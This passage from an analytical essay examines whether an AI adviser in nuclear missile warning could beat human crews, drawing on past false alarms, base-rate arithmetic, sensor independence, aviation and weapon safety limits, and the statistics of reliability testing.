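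The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft's climb correctly. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major part in the crew's error. The crew had decided that they were under attack and interpreted the numbers to fit that belief. The equipment was also partly to blame, because the large displays did not show altitude and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

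The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. Two trained captains thus reached opposite conclusions about one aircraft within a few minutes. There is no such comparison for Petrov. But the Sides was not in the gunfight, so the difference may owe as much to the situation as to the captains themselves.

Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 began with a drill, according to the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated it. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency started the drill unannounced at a change of shift. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer said he heard only that sentence. The other warning officers in the room understood that it was a drill, but he selected the live alert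 and clicked to confirm it. People across the state received a phone alert telling them to take shelter from an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

No sensor had reported anything, and the officer had no connection to nuclear forces. The alert came from a civil agency with far weaker safeguards than NORAD's, where one person could send it alone, so it would be wrong to treat his mistake as typical of missile-warning crews. Still, he misunderstood a plain message that his colleagues understood, and state investigators reported that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. An average human error rate would hide such large differences between individuals.

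### Volunteers in the president's chair

Researchers can run the same warning many times with volunteers. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. A participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president and soon learns of an incoming nuclear strike. Advisers present retaliatory options, and the participant has minutes to choose before the strike would destroy America's land-based missiles.

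Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where Weiner and Kütt were visiting researchers, describes one experiment and two controlled observations, held between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. It does not give the number of participants. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds of participants launched, "even when warned of uncertainty or potential false alarms". Press coverage of the early sessions put the share nearer 90 per cent, perhaps because it described a different group. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, with a release date of December 2025, so that others can check the findings.

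Neither figure is an error rate, though both are alarming if the warning might be false. A participant who thinks an attack is probably real and believes in retaliation can launch without misreading anything. Measuring errors would require presenting both real and false warnings and counting how often people could tell them apart. The volunteers also had no experience of the job and knew that nobody would die.

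The choice may depend heavily on how advisers present it. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested this. More people declined to launch when "don't launch" was a listed option than when they had to think of it themselves. Most of those who switched had otherwise picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president can always refuse to launch, but some people under pressure evidently forget that option.

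Larger surveys have found other inconsistencies. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. In one version the strike reduced expected American military deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. Support was lower in the second version, although the strike saved 8,000 troops in both. When respondents could choose between a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million, some who had earlier rejected any nuclear strike chose the smaller bomb, according to Scientific American.

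These respondents were members of the public recruited online, and they were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, not whether a warning was true. The surveys are therefore better evidence about how a leader chooses among options than about how a crew reads a sensor. They also suggest that people's error rate isn't fixed. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, proposes printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options. If such a small change improves decisions, an AI adviser ought to be compared with people who have the revised page.

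### A model that has to assume the answer

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk of war between the United States and Russia from false alarms, and how much of that risk depends on human judgement. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to cause a disaster. Here, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the national leader, and the leader has to launch. They treated alarms as random events with a steady average rate and ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from a range.

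| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | The Cuban missile crisis as the one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The same crisis |
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year in each country | The same counts |
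| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false warning in calm times | Anywhere from 0 to 1, averaging one-third | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1, averaging one-half | No cases |

The model also treats an alarm during a crisis as a serious sign of attack if officers cannot explain it in time. If explaining an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, the model's formula leaves about 1 per cent of alarms unexplained after 16 minutes, the most likely time available to Russian leaders facing land-based missiles. It leaves about 40 per cent unexplained after 3.25 minutes, the most likely time available to American leaders facing submarine-launched missiles.

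The model's average result is a 2 per cent chance per year that one side launches because of a false alarm, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent. Barrett and colleagues admit that their alarm counts are decades old and that they may have overestimated the chance of a crisis. The years without such a war don't rule out their average, because at a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 37 years they consider would be about 47 per cent.

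The last two rows of the table matter most for the human baseline. When something has not happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues give its probability *p* the distribution (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which has an average of 1/(*n* + 2). The average is one-third after one opportunity and one-half after none, when every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely. These averages reflect a lack of data and are not findings about leaders.

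Barrett and colleagues list the leader's response among the four groups of inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty, along with decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences and whether the apparent attack comes from land or sea. They don't say how much each contributes. The assumed chance of launching varies across its own 90 per cent interval by a factor of 19 in a crisis and about 30 in calm times, while the final result varies by a factor of 350. On this rough comparison, the assumed human response could explain a large part of the range, but not all of it.

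The model's average risk depends directly on how often leaders would launch on a false warning. If they would do so only one time in 100, in calm and crisis alike, that risk would fall from 2 per cent a year to about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. One case from 1995 cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. The model is useful for comparing policies, such as keeping submarines further from the other side's coast, but it can't provide a human error rate because that rate is one of its inputs.

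### What a machine would have to match

People have been best at using knowledge from outside the warning system, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts in 1960 or the newness of Petrov's satellites in 1983. An AI system could have access to such facts, but it would have to recognise which of them mattered in a situation it had not been prepared for. It would be especially difficult for software to doubt an instrument that supplied all its information. The Vincennes crew and the officer in Hawaii failed at this too, so the standard for AI to match is how good officers perform at their best.

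Political context can also mislead. According to Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning. This rule helped officers dismiss a strange signal in quiet times, but in a crisis the tension itself could count as one sign and a single faulty sensor could supply the other. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. An AI system that learned to use context as people do could also learn to count tension as evidence of an attack.

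Software could most easily prevent the more mechanical human errors. A program that compared successive altitude readings would not have reported a climbing airliner as descending, however frightened the crew was. It would apply the same rule at any hour, and it could check for an exercise label every time. None of this needs advanced AI, or even machine learning. Software could also reduce the differences between officers' judgements, but if every command post used the same program, they would all get the same cases wrong, with no independent crew like that of USS Sides to disagree.

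## How low the error rate would have to be

An AI adviser could make fewer mistakes than any officer and still be wrong nearly every time it reported an attack. Real attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is very low. Nobody knows the human error rate, so we can't say how accurate the adviser would have to be to outperform people. But under stated assumptions, we can calculate how accurate it would have to be before officers had good reason to believe its reports.

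### One attack among a million events

The calculation uses Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence should change a belief. We take the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives and multiply them by how many times more often such evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The starting odds come from the base rate, which here is how often an ambiguous event turns out to be a real attack.

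Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, so that one event in a million is an attack. An AI adviser assesses every event, catching 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly reporting an attack in one harmless event out of 10,000. Over 1,000 years it will raise about 100 false alarms and almost certainly report the one real attack, so about 1 per cent of its attack reports will be correct.

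If the false-alarm rate is one in a million, the adviser will raise about one false alarm for each real attack, so about half of its attack reports will be right. At one in 100 million, about 99 per cent of them will be right. A report of an attack is more likely to be right than wrong only if false reports are rarer than real attacks.

The table shows how likely an attack report is to be right if attacks are more or less common than in the example.

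| Real attacks come | False alarm in 1 of 10,000 events | 1 of a million | 1 of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

History is weak evidence for which row is right. The United States has faced a nuclear-armed rival for 77 years without a nuclear attack. The chance of going that long without one would be about 46 per cent if attacks came once a century on average, 93 per cent if they came once in 1,000 years, and 99 per cent if they came once in 10,000.

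The number of ambiguous events matters as much as the error rate. With 10,000 events a year instead of 1,000, the middle row of the table would become the bottom one. The 1,000 is a rough guess. Barrett and colleagues used counts of 43 to 255 American conferences a year on possible threats, while a Space Force general quoted by Grim (2025), in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, said that crews had tracked tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. More sensitive sensors will increase the number. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that as a screening system checks more cases for a fixed number of targets, the chance that an alert is right falls towards zero. If an adviser's error rate per event stayed the same, its warnings would therefore become less likely to be right each time the military added sensors.

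People easily confuse how rarely a detector errs with how likely its alarm is to be true. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper about the search for extraterrestrial signals, gives the example of a detector with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a million signals, ten of them artificial. The detector would also flag about 1,000 natural signals, so the chance that a flagged signal is extraterrestrial is about 1 per cent. Someone who hears the alarm might mistakenly put it at 99.9 per cent.

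The moon alarm of 1960 may have involved the same confusion. *Man and Machine* (2013) also reports the 99.9 per cent certainty attached to the alarm. If that figure described how rarely the equipment reacted to something harmless, it gave little indication of whether missiles were coming. NORAD's deputy commander was in effect asking about the base rate when he asked where Khrushchev was.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that a program for detecting intruders needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. None of the data-mining methods popular at the time could get below about one false alarm in 1,000, so none proved viable, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022). Nuclear attacks are far rarer than intrusions, so a system for detecting them would need an even lower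 false-alarm rate for its alarms to be as reliable.

Because attacks are so rare, the adviser would almost always be right when it reported that nothing was wrong. In the first version of the example, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag one harmless event every ten years and clear the rest. After it cleared an event, the chance that the event was an attack would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million. Most of that reassurance comes from the low base rate, not from the adviser, but the adviser would still save work. A filter for false tracks can therefore be useful at an error rate far too high for a system meant to convince a president that an attack was under way.

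A false alarm causes a war only if someone believes it, and people have more reason to believe a better system. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) thought that serious false alarms might well be less likely in the American warning system than in the Russian one. But he feared that American operators regarded their system as so reliable that they would not question a credible false warning, and that this might make the overall risk of a mistaken launch higher.

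Suppose that leaders in the example were as likely to act on a report of an attack as the report was to be right. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, they would get a false report every ten years and act on about 1 per cent of them, or one mistaken launch in about 1,000 years. At one in a million, they would get a false report once in 1,000 years and act on half of them, or one mistaken launch in about 2,000 years. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 would therefore only halve the rate of mistaken launches. Cutting them by another factor of 100 would reduce it to one in about 100,000 years. Real leaders would not follow such a formula, and many would refuse to launch on any warning. Still, most of the benefit of a better adviser could come late, after a long period in which leaders believed its warnings even though it was not yet reliable enough to justify that trust.

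### What a crisis changes

In a crisis an attack becomes more likely, so a warning is more likely to be true. Ambiguous events also become more common, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and switch on more sensors. An ordinary month in the example has about 83 ambiguous events and a one in 12,000 chance of an attack. If a month of crisis has 1,000 events and a one in 100 chance of an attack, the chance that any given event is an attack rises tenfold, to one in 100,000.

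With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, an adviser's reports of an attack would then be right about 9 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. But the chance of at least one false report during the month would also rise, from less than 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Officers would have more reason to believe the adviser in the month when it was most likely to give a false report, though most of its reports of an attack would still be wrong. These figures assume that the adviser judges each event as well as it did in peacetime, which is optimistic if the events look unlike those it learned from.

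Analysts at RAND note that people in a crisis may also be more disposed to launch missiles when they see apparently credible signs of an attack. They add that sometimes only one side thinks there is a crisis, as may have been true of Soviet leaders during the Able Archer episode of 1983. The two governments would then be using very different base rates, and an American AI adviser set for normal conditions would have used the wrong one to judge Soviet behaviour.

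The adviser could estimate the base rate itself from news and intelligence, but if it raised its estimate of the probability of an attack because relations were bad, officers might raise it again for the same reason and become too confident. To prevent this, the adviser could report how much more likely the sensor data would be in an attack than without one, and leave the political background to people. The Pentagon requested a "confidence score" in its recent solicitation for a space-threat system, but such a score on its own could mean either this ratio or the probability of an attack.

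Podvig argued that leaders might believe a false warning even in peacetime, when relations are good. Relations can worsen quickly, and a serious enough accident could change leaders' view of them at once. A false warning is also hard to recognise because everyone in the command system does the same things as in a real attack.

### False alarms against misses

A stricter threshold for reporting an attack also makes a machine miss more real attacks, so the three false-alarm rates in the example can't come from one machine at different thresholds.

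Suppose that the adviser gives each event a score, and that the scores of harmless events and of attacks follow bell curves of the same width. Suppose also that it catches 99 per cent of attacks with one false alarm in 10,000 events. If engineers raise the score needed to trigger an alarm until false alarms fall to one in a million, the adviser will catch only about 90 per cent of attacks. At one in 100 million, it will catch about 67 per cent. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at such extremes, but reducing false alarms this way would still mean missing more attacks.

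Better evidence could reduce both kinds of error, but it usually takes time to arrive. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses Pearl Harbor to develop a mathematical model of when an intelligence analyst should warn a leader. The analyst must balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, and also allow for how long the planned response takes. An adviser that waited ten more minutes for radar data might make far fewer errors of both kinds, but its advice would come too late for a president who had seven minutes to decide.

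A single accuracy figure hides all of this. In the example, a program that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time but would miss every attack. Nearly all events are harmless, so overall accuracy mostly measures how the system handles harmless events.

The same difficulty affects any comparison between an AI system and a human crew. Imagine that over 1,000 years and one attack, the AI would raise one false alarm and have a 10 per cent chance of missing the attack, while the crew would raise 100 false alarms and have a 1 per cent chance of missing it. The AI would make far fewer errors in total, but someone who thought a miss more than 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the crew. That ratio could make sense if later checks would catch nearly every false alarm, but it looks very high if a false alarm could lead straight to a launch. Governments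 could reasonably disagree about the ratio, because a state with submarines safely at sea loses less by missing an attack than one whose missiles all sit in known silos.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what leaders would do with the warning, as with the policy of delayed retaliation described earlier. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled the reliability of the American warning and command system and compared four response policies, from launching under attack to launching only on impact. They concluded that the choice of policy should, in turn, depend partly on how reliable the information is.

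Suppose a president believes that launching on a false warning would be 100 times worse than failing to respond in time to a real attack. That president should want to be at least 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching. If the initial odds of an attack are one in a million, reaching that level of certainty requires evidence that is 100 million times more likely to appear in an attack than without one. A single sensor is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, so warning systems combine several.

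### What a second sensor adds

If two sensor channels each raise a false alarm in one event out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in about one event out of a million. In the example, requiring both to agree reduces false reports from one every year to one every 1,000 years. It also means missing more attacks. If each channel detects 99 per cent of attacks, both will detect about 98 per cent.

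The benefit disappears quickly if the channels share causes of error, as with the alarm system and its checker described earlier. The table is based on an assumed 1,000 harmless events a year.

| Share of each channel's false alarms with a common cause | Both channels wrong together | Time between joint false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 events | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 500 years |
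| 1% | About 1 in 90,000 | About 90 years |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 10 years |

If one false alarm in ten has a common cause, roughly as in that earlier case, a report of an attack is right about 1 per cent of the time instead of half the time. A third channel subject to the same cause would make almost no difference.

A single AI model that reads both infrared satellite and radar data could introduce a common cause of error. The sensors would still fail for different physical reasons, but one set of learned rules would interpret both. Hruby and Miller cited reports that NORAD was already working with the Defense Innovation Unit on Pathfinder, a system that fuses data from military, commercial and government sensors. They also warned that real training data are scarce, so developers would have to add simulated data, and that people might not notice an error or be able to reach an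 independent answer in time. If the simulations showed missiles behaving unrealistically, the model could misread both the infrared and the radar data.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many errors such a model's two readings would share. The rate of joint false alarms would be one in a million events if the errors were independent, and one in 1,000, the same as with a single sensor, if the readings shared all of them. Using a separate model for each sensor would help, but less so if the same contractor trained both models on the same simulations.

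A single model that uses both infrared and radar data can detect contradictions that separate models can't, such as an infrared reading of 20 missiles when radar shows none where they should be. With enough good data, it should do better than a simple rule that both sensors must agree. But the data in nuclear warning are poor, and a government could get much of the benefit by running the combined model alongside the separate ones and treating a warning as confirmed only if all of them agree.

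Adding channels can also create new kinds of error, as Sagan warned about backups. Podvig considered proposals to put acoustic or video sensors beside missile silos so that each country could confirm that the other had not launched. He argued that if one of those sensors stopped transmitting in a crisis, officers might suspect tampering.

Barrett and colleagues also assume that the United States and Russia require both kinds of sensor to report an attack in calm times but would accept one in a crisis, when a second check is most needed, to gain time. They acknowledge that analysts dispute this and that governments may want to keep their policy unclear. If the assumption is right, a single channel that errs once in 1,000 events would produce about one false report of an attack in a crisis month with 1,000 ambiguous events. If two independent channels with that error rate had to agree, the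 chance of a false report that month would be about one in 1,000.

### Limits for weapons and airliners

Engineers in two other fields already work to numerical limits this strict. The American limits on accidental nuclear detonation date from 1968. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar quoted in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, says the chance of a weapon detonating prematurely must be no more than one in a billion in its normal environment and one in a million in an abnormal one, such as a fire. The first limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime. Designers meet these limits mainly with passive physical features, which keep the weapon safe without anyone having to act.

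These limits do not apply to a mistaken decision. The U.S. Department of Energy's current order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), aims to prevent unintended or unauthorised detonation and deliberate unauthorised use. A president who orders a strike because of a false warning has authorised it, and the weapons would work as intended.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators chose this number because they wanted system failures to cause no more than one accident in 10 million flight hours, and they assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions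 that could cause one.

A warning system that ran all year and produced one false report of an attack per billion hours would produce one about every 114,000 years, or one per 114 million events in the example. This is close to the strictest false-alarm rate considered above, at which about 99 per cent of attack reports would be correct. Saltini and Pan suggested a limit for accidental launch of one in ten million a year, which is almost 90 times stricter. However, their limit applies to the whole command system, and a false report would still have to get past other safeguards to cause a launch.

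The FAA's rules about independence would be easier to adopt than its numerical limit. The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely it is, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, a model that used both infrared and radar data would count as one channel until its developers proved otherwise. The FAA also generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because the assumptions behind it are uncertain.

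The number covers fewer kinds of failure than it appears to. The FAA's definition of outside events leaves out sabotage, while an AI adviser on nuclear warning would face opponents trying to deceive it. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act on it, the analysis treats their response as successful. Whether officers respond correctly is a large part of the question in nuclear warning.

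Weapons and airliners also have a clearer safe state. A bomb that fails to detonate in a fire has worked as intended, and an airliner can keep flying on one engine or divert to another airport. A warning system that goes silent may be missing an attack, so engineers can't make it safe by having it do nothing when the evidence is unclear.

These differences cause problems for an adviser that classifies sensor tracks, but its developers could at least define an error and count events. Developers of an adviser that judges a rival's intentions could not do even that. A limit of one error in a million requires a unit to count, and it is unclear whether one judgement of intent covers a speech, a troop movement or a whole crisis. The rival's leaders may not have decided what to do, in which case there is no correct answer. Their decision may also depend on how the other side acts on the adviser's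 advice. If the adviser reports that an attack is coming, its government puts its forces on alert, and the rival then attacks out of fear, the warning would be recorded as correct even though it helped cause the attack.

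## Whether such a low rate could be shown by testing

The simplest way to show that a classifier rarely raises false alarms is to run it on many harmless events and count its mistakes. If it makes none, testers still have to estimate how high its true error rate could be, because a poor system can pass by chance.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system raises a false alarm on each harmless event with probability *p*, independently of the other events. The chance that it raises none in *n* events is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. If a test produces no false alarms, the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence is the value at which such a result would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e<sup>−*np*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

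Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

The table applies the rule to the three false-alarm rates above. The last column uses the 6,500 potential missile events a month that American crews track.

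| Rate to be shown | Faultless events needed | Time at 1,000 events a year | Time at 6,500 events a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 years | 5 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 years | 38 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300,000 years | 3,800 years |

Testers could therefore check within months whether a filter for false tracks meets the modest error rate it needs, but they could not check whether a system meant to convince a president meets the rate that it needs.

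The table also understates how much testing might be needed, because it assumes the system makes no mistakes during the test. A system whose true error rate was exactly one in a million would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for that rate, and a system with a tenth of that error rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. One mistake during the test would raise the number of events needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

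How often a system misses an attack must be tested separately. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 per cent would require about 300 real attacks, all of them detected, and there have been no real attacks to test it on.

### Why more testing and better statistics fall short

Engineers have already faced this problem with flight computers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run one copy for 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

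Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them fast. A nuclear warning adviser could be such a system. If it took a tenth of a second to assess an event, one computer could assess three million events in three and a half days. But the testers would need three million different, realistic events and the right answer to each. Running the same 1,000 recordings 3,000 times is no substitute, because if the program always gives the same answer to the same input, testers learn nothing new from the repeats.

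Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose almost fourfold, but total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Programmers tend to start by finding the faults that cause the most failures, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

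Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion of the software, a faultless period of length *t*<sub>0</sub> gives a *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) chance of a further faultless period of length *t*. The chance of a second period as long as the first is therefore 50 per cent. Ten years without a false alarm would give only about a 1 per cent chance of another 1,000 years without one.

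To show a lower failure rate than testing alone can, testers need good reasons to trust the software before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons and found them all too weak. Someone who started with no opinion of a development method, then saw it succeed ten times out of ten, should still give it about an 8 per cent chance of failing the next time. Mathematical proofs can be very strong, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

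A later approach, conservative Bayesian inference, makes better use of such reasons. Assessors state only a belief they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the system meets its design goal. The method then takes the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the claim that driverless cars cause fatal crashes no more often than people do. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Assessors who were already 90 per cent sure that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million, while those who were only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million.

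With the same two starting beliefs, the three million events needed to show a false-alarm rate of one in a million would become about 750,000 or 5.2 million. At 1,000 events a year, even the lower figure would take 750 years to reach. The strong belief also needs a basis. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means, but a warning system has no equivalent of a safe stop.

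A single error can outweigh a long record of correct decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied an alarm that can fail by a false alarm or a miss. In one case, the alarm makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. A cautious assessor who treats the two kinds of error separately would need some 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, about 1,000 times as many as one who combines them. With weaker prior evidence, no number would be enough. An error is strong evidence that the system is bad if the assessor had allowed that a good system might never make that kind of error.

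Engineers would change the software after a serious error, and the old record would then describe a program no longer in use. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a method for applying some of the old evidence to the new version, if assessors know how the two versions' failure rates are related. It also warns against extrapolating from past improvement, which is roughly what people do when they expect AI advisers to overtake human ones because AI has been getting better.

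As with the two sensors described earlier, the error rates of two channels can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. If they are, a joint rate of one in a million could be shown by testing each channel separately to one error in 1,000 events, which takes only 3,000 faultless events. Butler and Finelli thought independence a reasonable assumption for failures of physically separated hardware, but not for software. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Testers therefore have to look for two programs' joint errors directly, and showing that these occur less than once in a million events again takes three million events.

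This does not rule out software that is good enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence, and complained that people had read a fixed numerical limit into their earlier work. In 1993 they had pointed out that even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk where people are known to fail often, as in surgery. It can be much easier to test whether a machine is better than people than whether it is nearly perfect.

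### How driverless cars passed a test of this kind

Driverless cars are the best example. On 24 September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published new safety figures covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. Its cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. They were in about 180 crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer than the more than 1,000 expected of human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

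Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven on similar types of road in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear of an estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for them. It does not adjust the figure for serious crashes, so that comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

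This is a company's analysis of its own product, but its methods have been peer reviewed and outsiders can download the data. However, the cities have little snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that the cars are safer than a careful driver. That distinction would matter a good deal for nuclear warning, where the AI would be compared with trained officers.

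Even here, deaths are the hardest outcome to judge because they are the rarest. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. At the national human rate that Zhao and colleagues used, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely support a claim that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

Waymo's record weakens Paul Scharre's warning about self-driving cars but supports his point about data. Conditions that are mostly missing in nuclear warning made it possible to show that the cars were safe.

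| Condition | Driverless taxis | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Enough bad outcomes to count | Over 1,000 expected injury crashes | No attacks and few serious false alarms |
| A known human error rate | Police records and mileage | None published |
| Clear outcomes | A crash leaves damage and a report | Clear within the hour for a missile track; perhaps never for a rival's intentions |
| Tolerable mistakes | One crash harms a few people | One mistake could start a war |
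| Testing under the conditions of use | The same streets every day | Crises are rare and unlike ordinary days |
| No determined opponent | Largely true | False |
| Open data | Outsiders can redo the sums | Mostly secret |

A system that filters out false tracks meets some of these conditions, since it handles thousands of events a month and its mistakes soon become apparent, but one that advises on escalation meets almost none of them.

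Waymo's figures also came only after the cars were on the road. To decide whether to deploy the cars, the company had to rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system was safe enough. A government would have to make the same decision about a warning system, but could not expect to get such figures later.

### Stand-ins for a real attack

Real missile launches are the closest available substitute for a real attack in testing. The two barrages fired towards Israel in April and October 2024 contained about 350 missiles. If a classifier had recognised every one, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1 per cent. But the rule assumes independent trials, and hundreds of missiles of a few types, fired from one region on two nights, are perhaps closer to two trials than to 350. They were also regional weapons, whereas an attack on the United States would use intercontinental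 and submarine-launched missiles, perhaps after an attempt to blind the satellites.

Test launches by Russia, China and others involve the kinds of missiles a warning system must recognise, but usually only one or two at a time, often from known sites and after a public notice. They are good evidence that a classifier can recognise a missile, but poor evidence that it would recognise an attack or avoid reporting one that isn't happening. In a fictional scenario by Saltini, set in 2029, a system that has identified every test launch correctly for four years reports a nonexistent salvo of Chinese submarine missiles during a war over Taiwan, possibly because of an odd combination of a submarine drill and the weather. A perfect record on test launches would not show how often the system mistakes something else for a launch.

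Simulation can supply any number of attacks, of any size. Saltini expected developers to rely heavily on it for training data, because real data are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now centred on whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether testers judge the outputs correctly. The moon alarm of 1960 illustrates the first doubt. Nobody had thought of the moon, so a simulator built that year would presumably have left it out, and the radar would have passed three million simulated events as easily as 3,000.

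Developers could also replay past incidents through the system. This is a useful minimum, since nobody should field a system that reports the 1983 sunlight reflections as missiles. But there are so few incidents that a system that correctly rejected all seven of the American, Soviet and Russian false alarms described earlier could still, at 95 per cent confidence, fail on as many as 35 per cent of similar cases. These alarms are also famous, and developers would almost certainly have designed or trained the system with them in mind, so its success on them would be weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Some of the original sensor data may also no longer exist, and developers cannot test an infrared classifier on a written account of what Petrov's screen showed.

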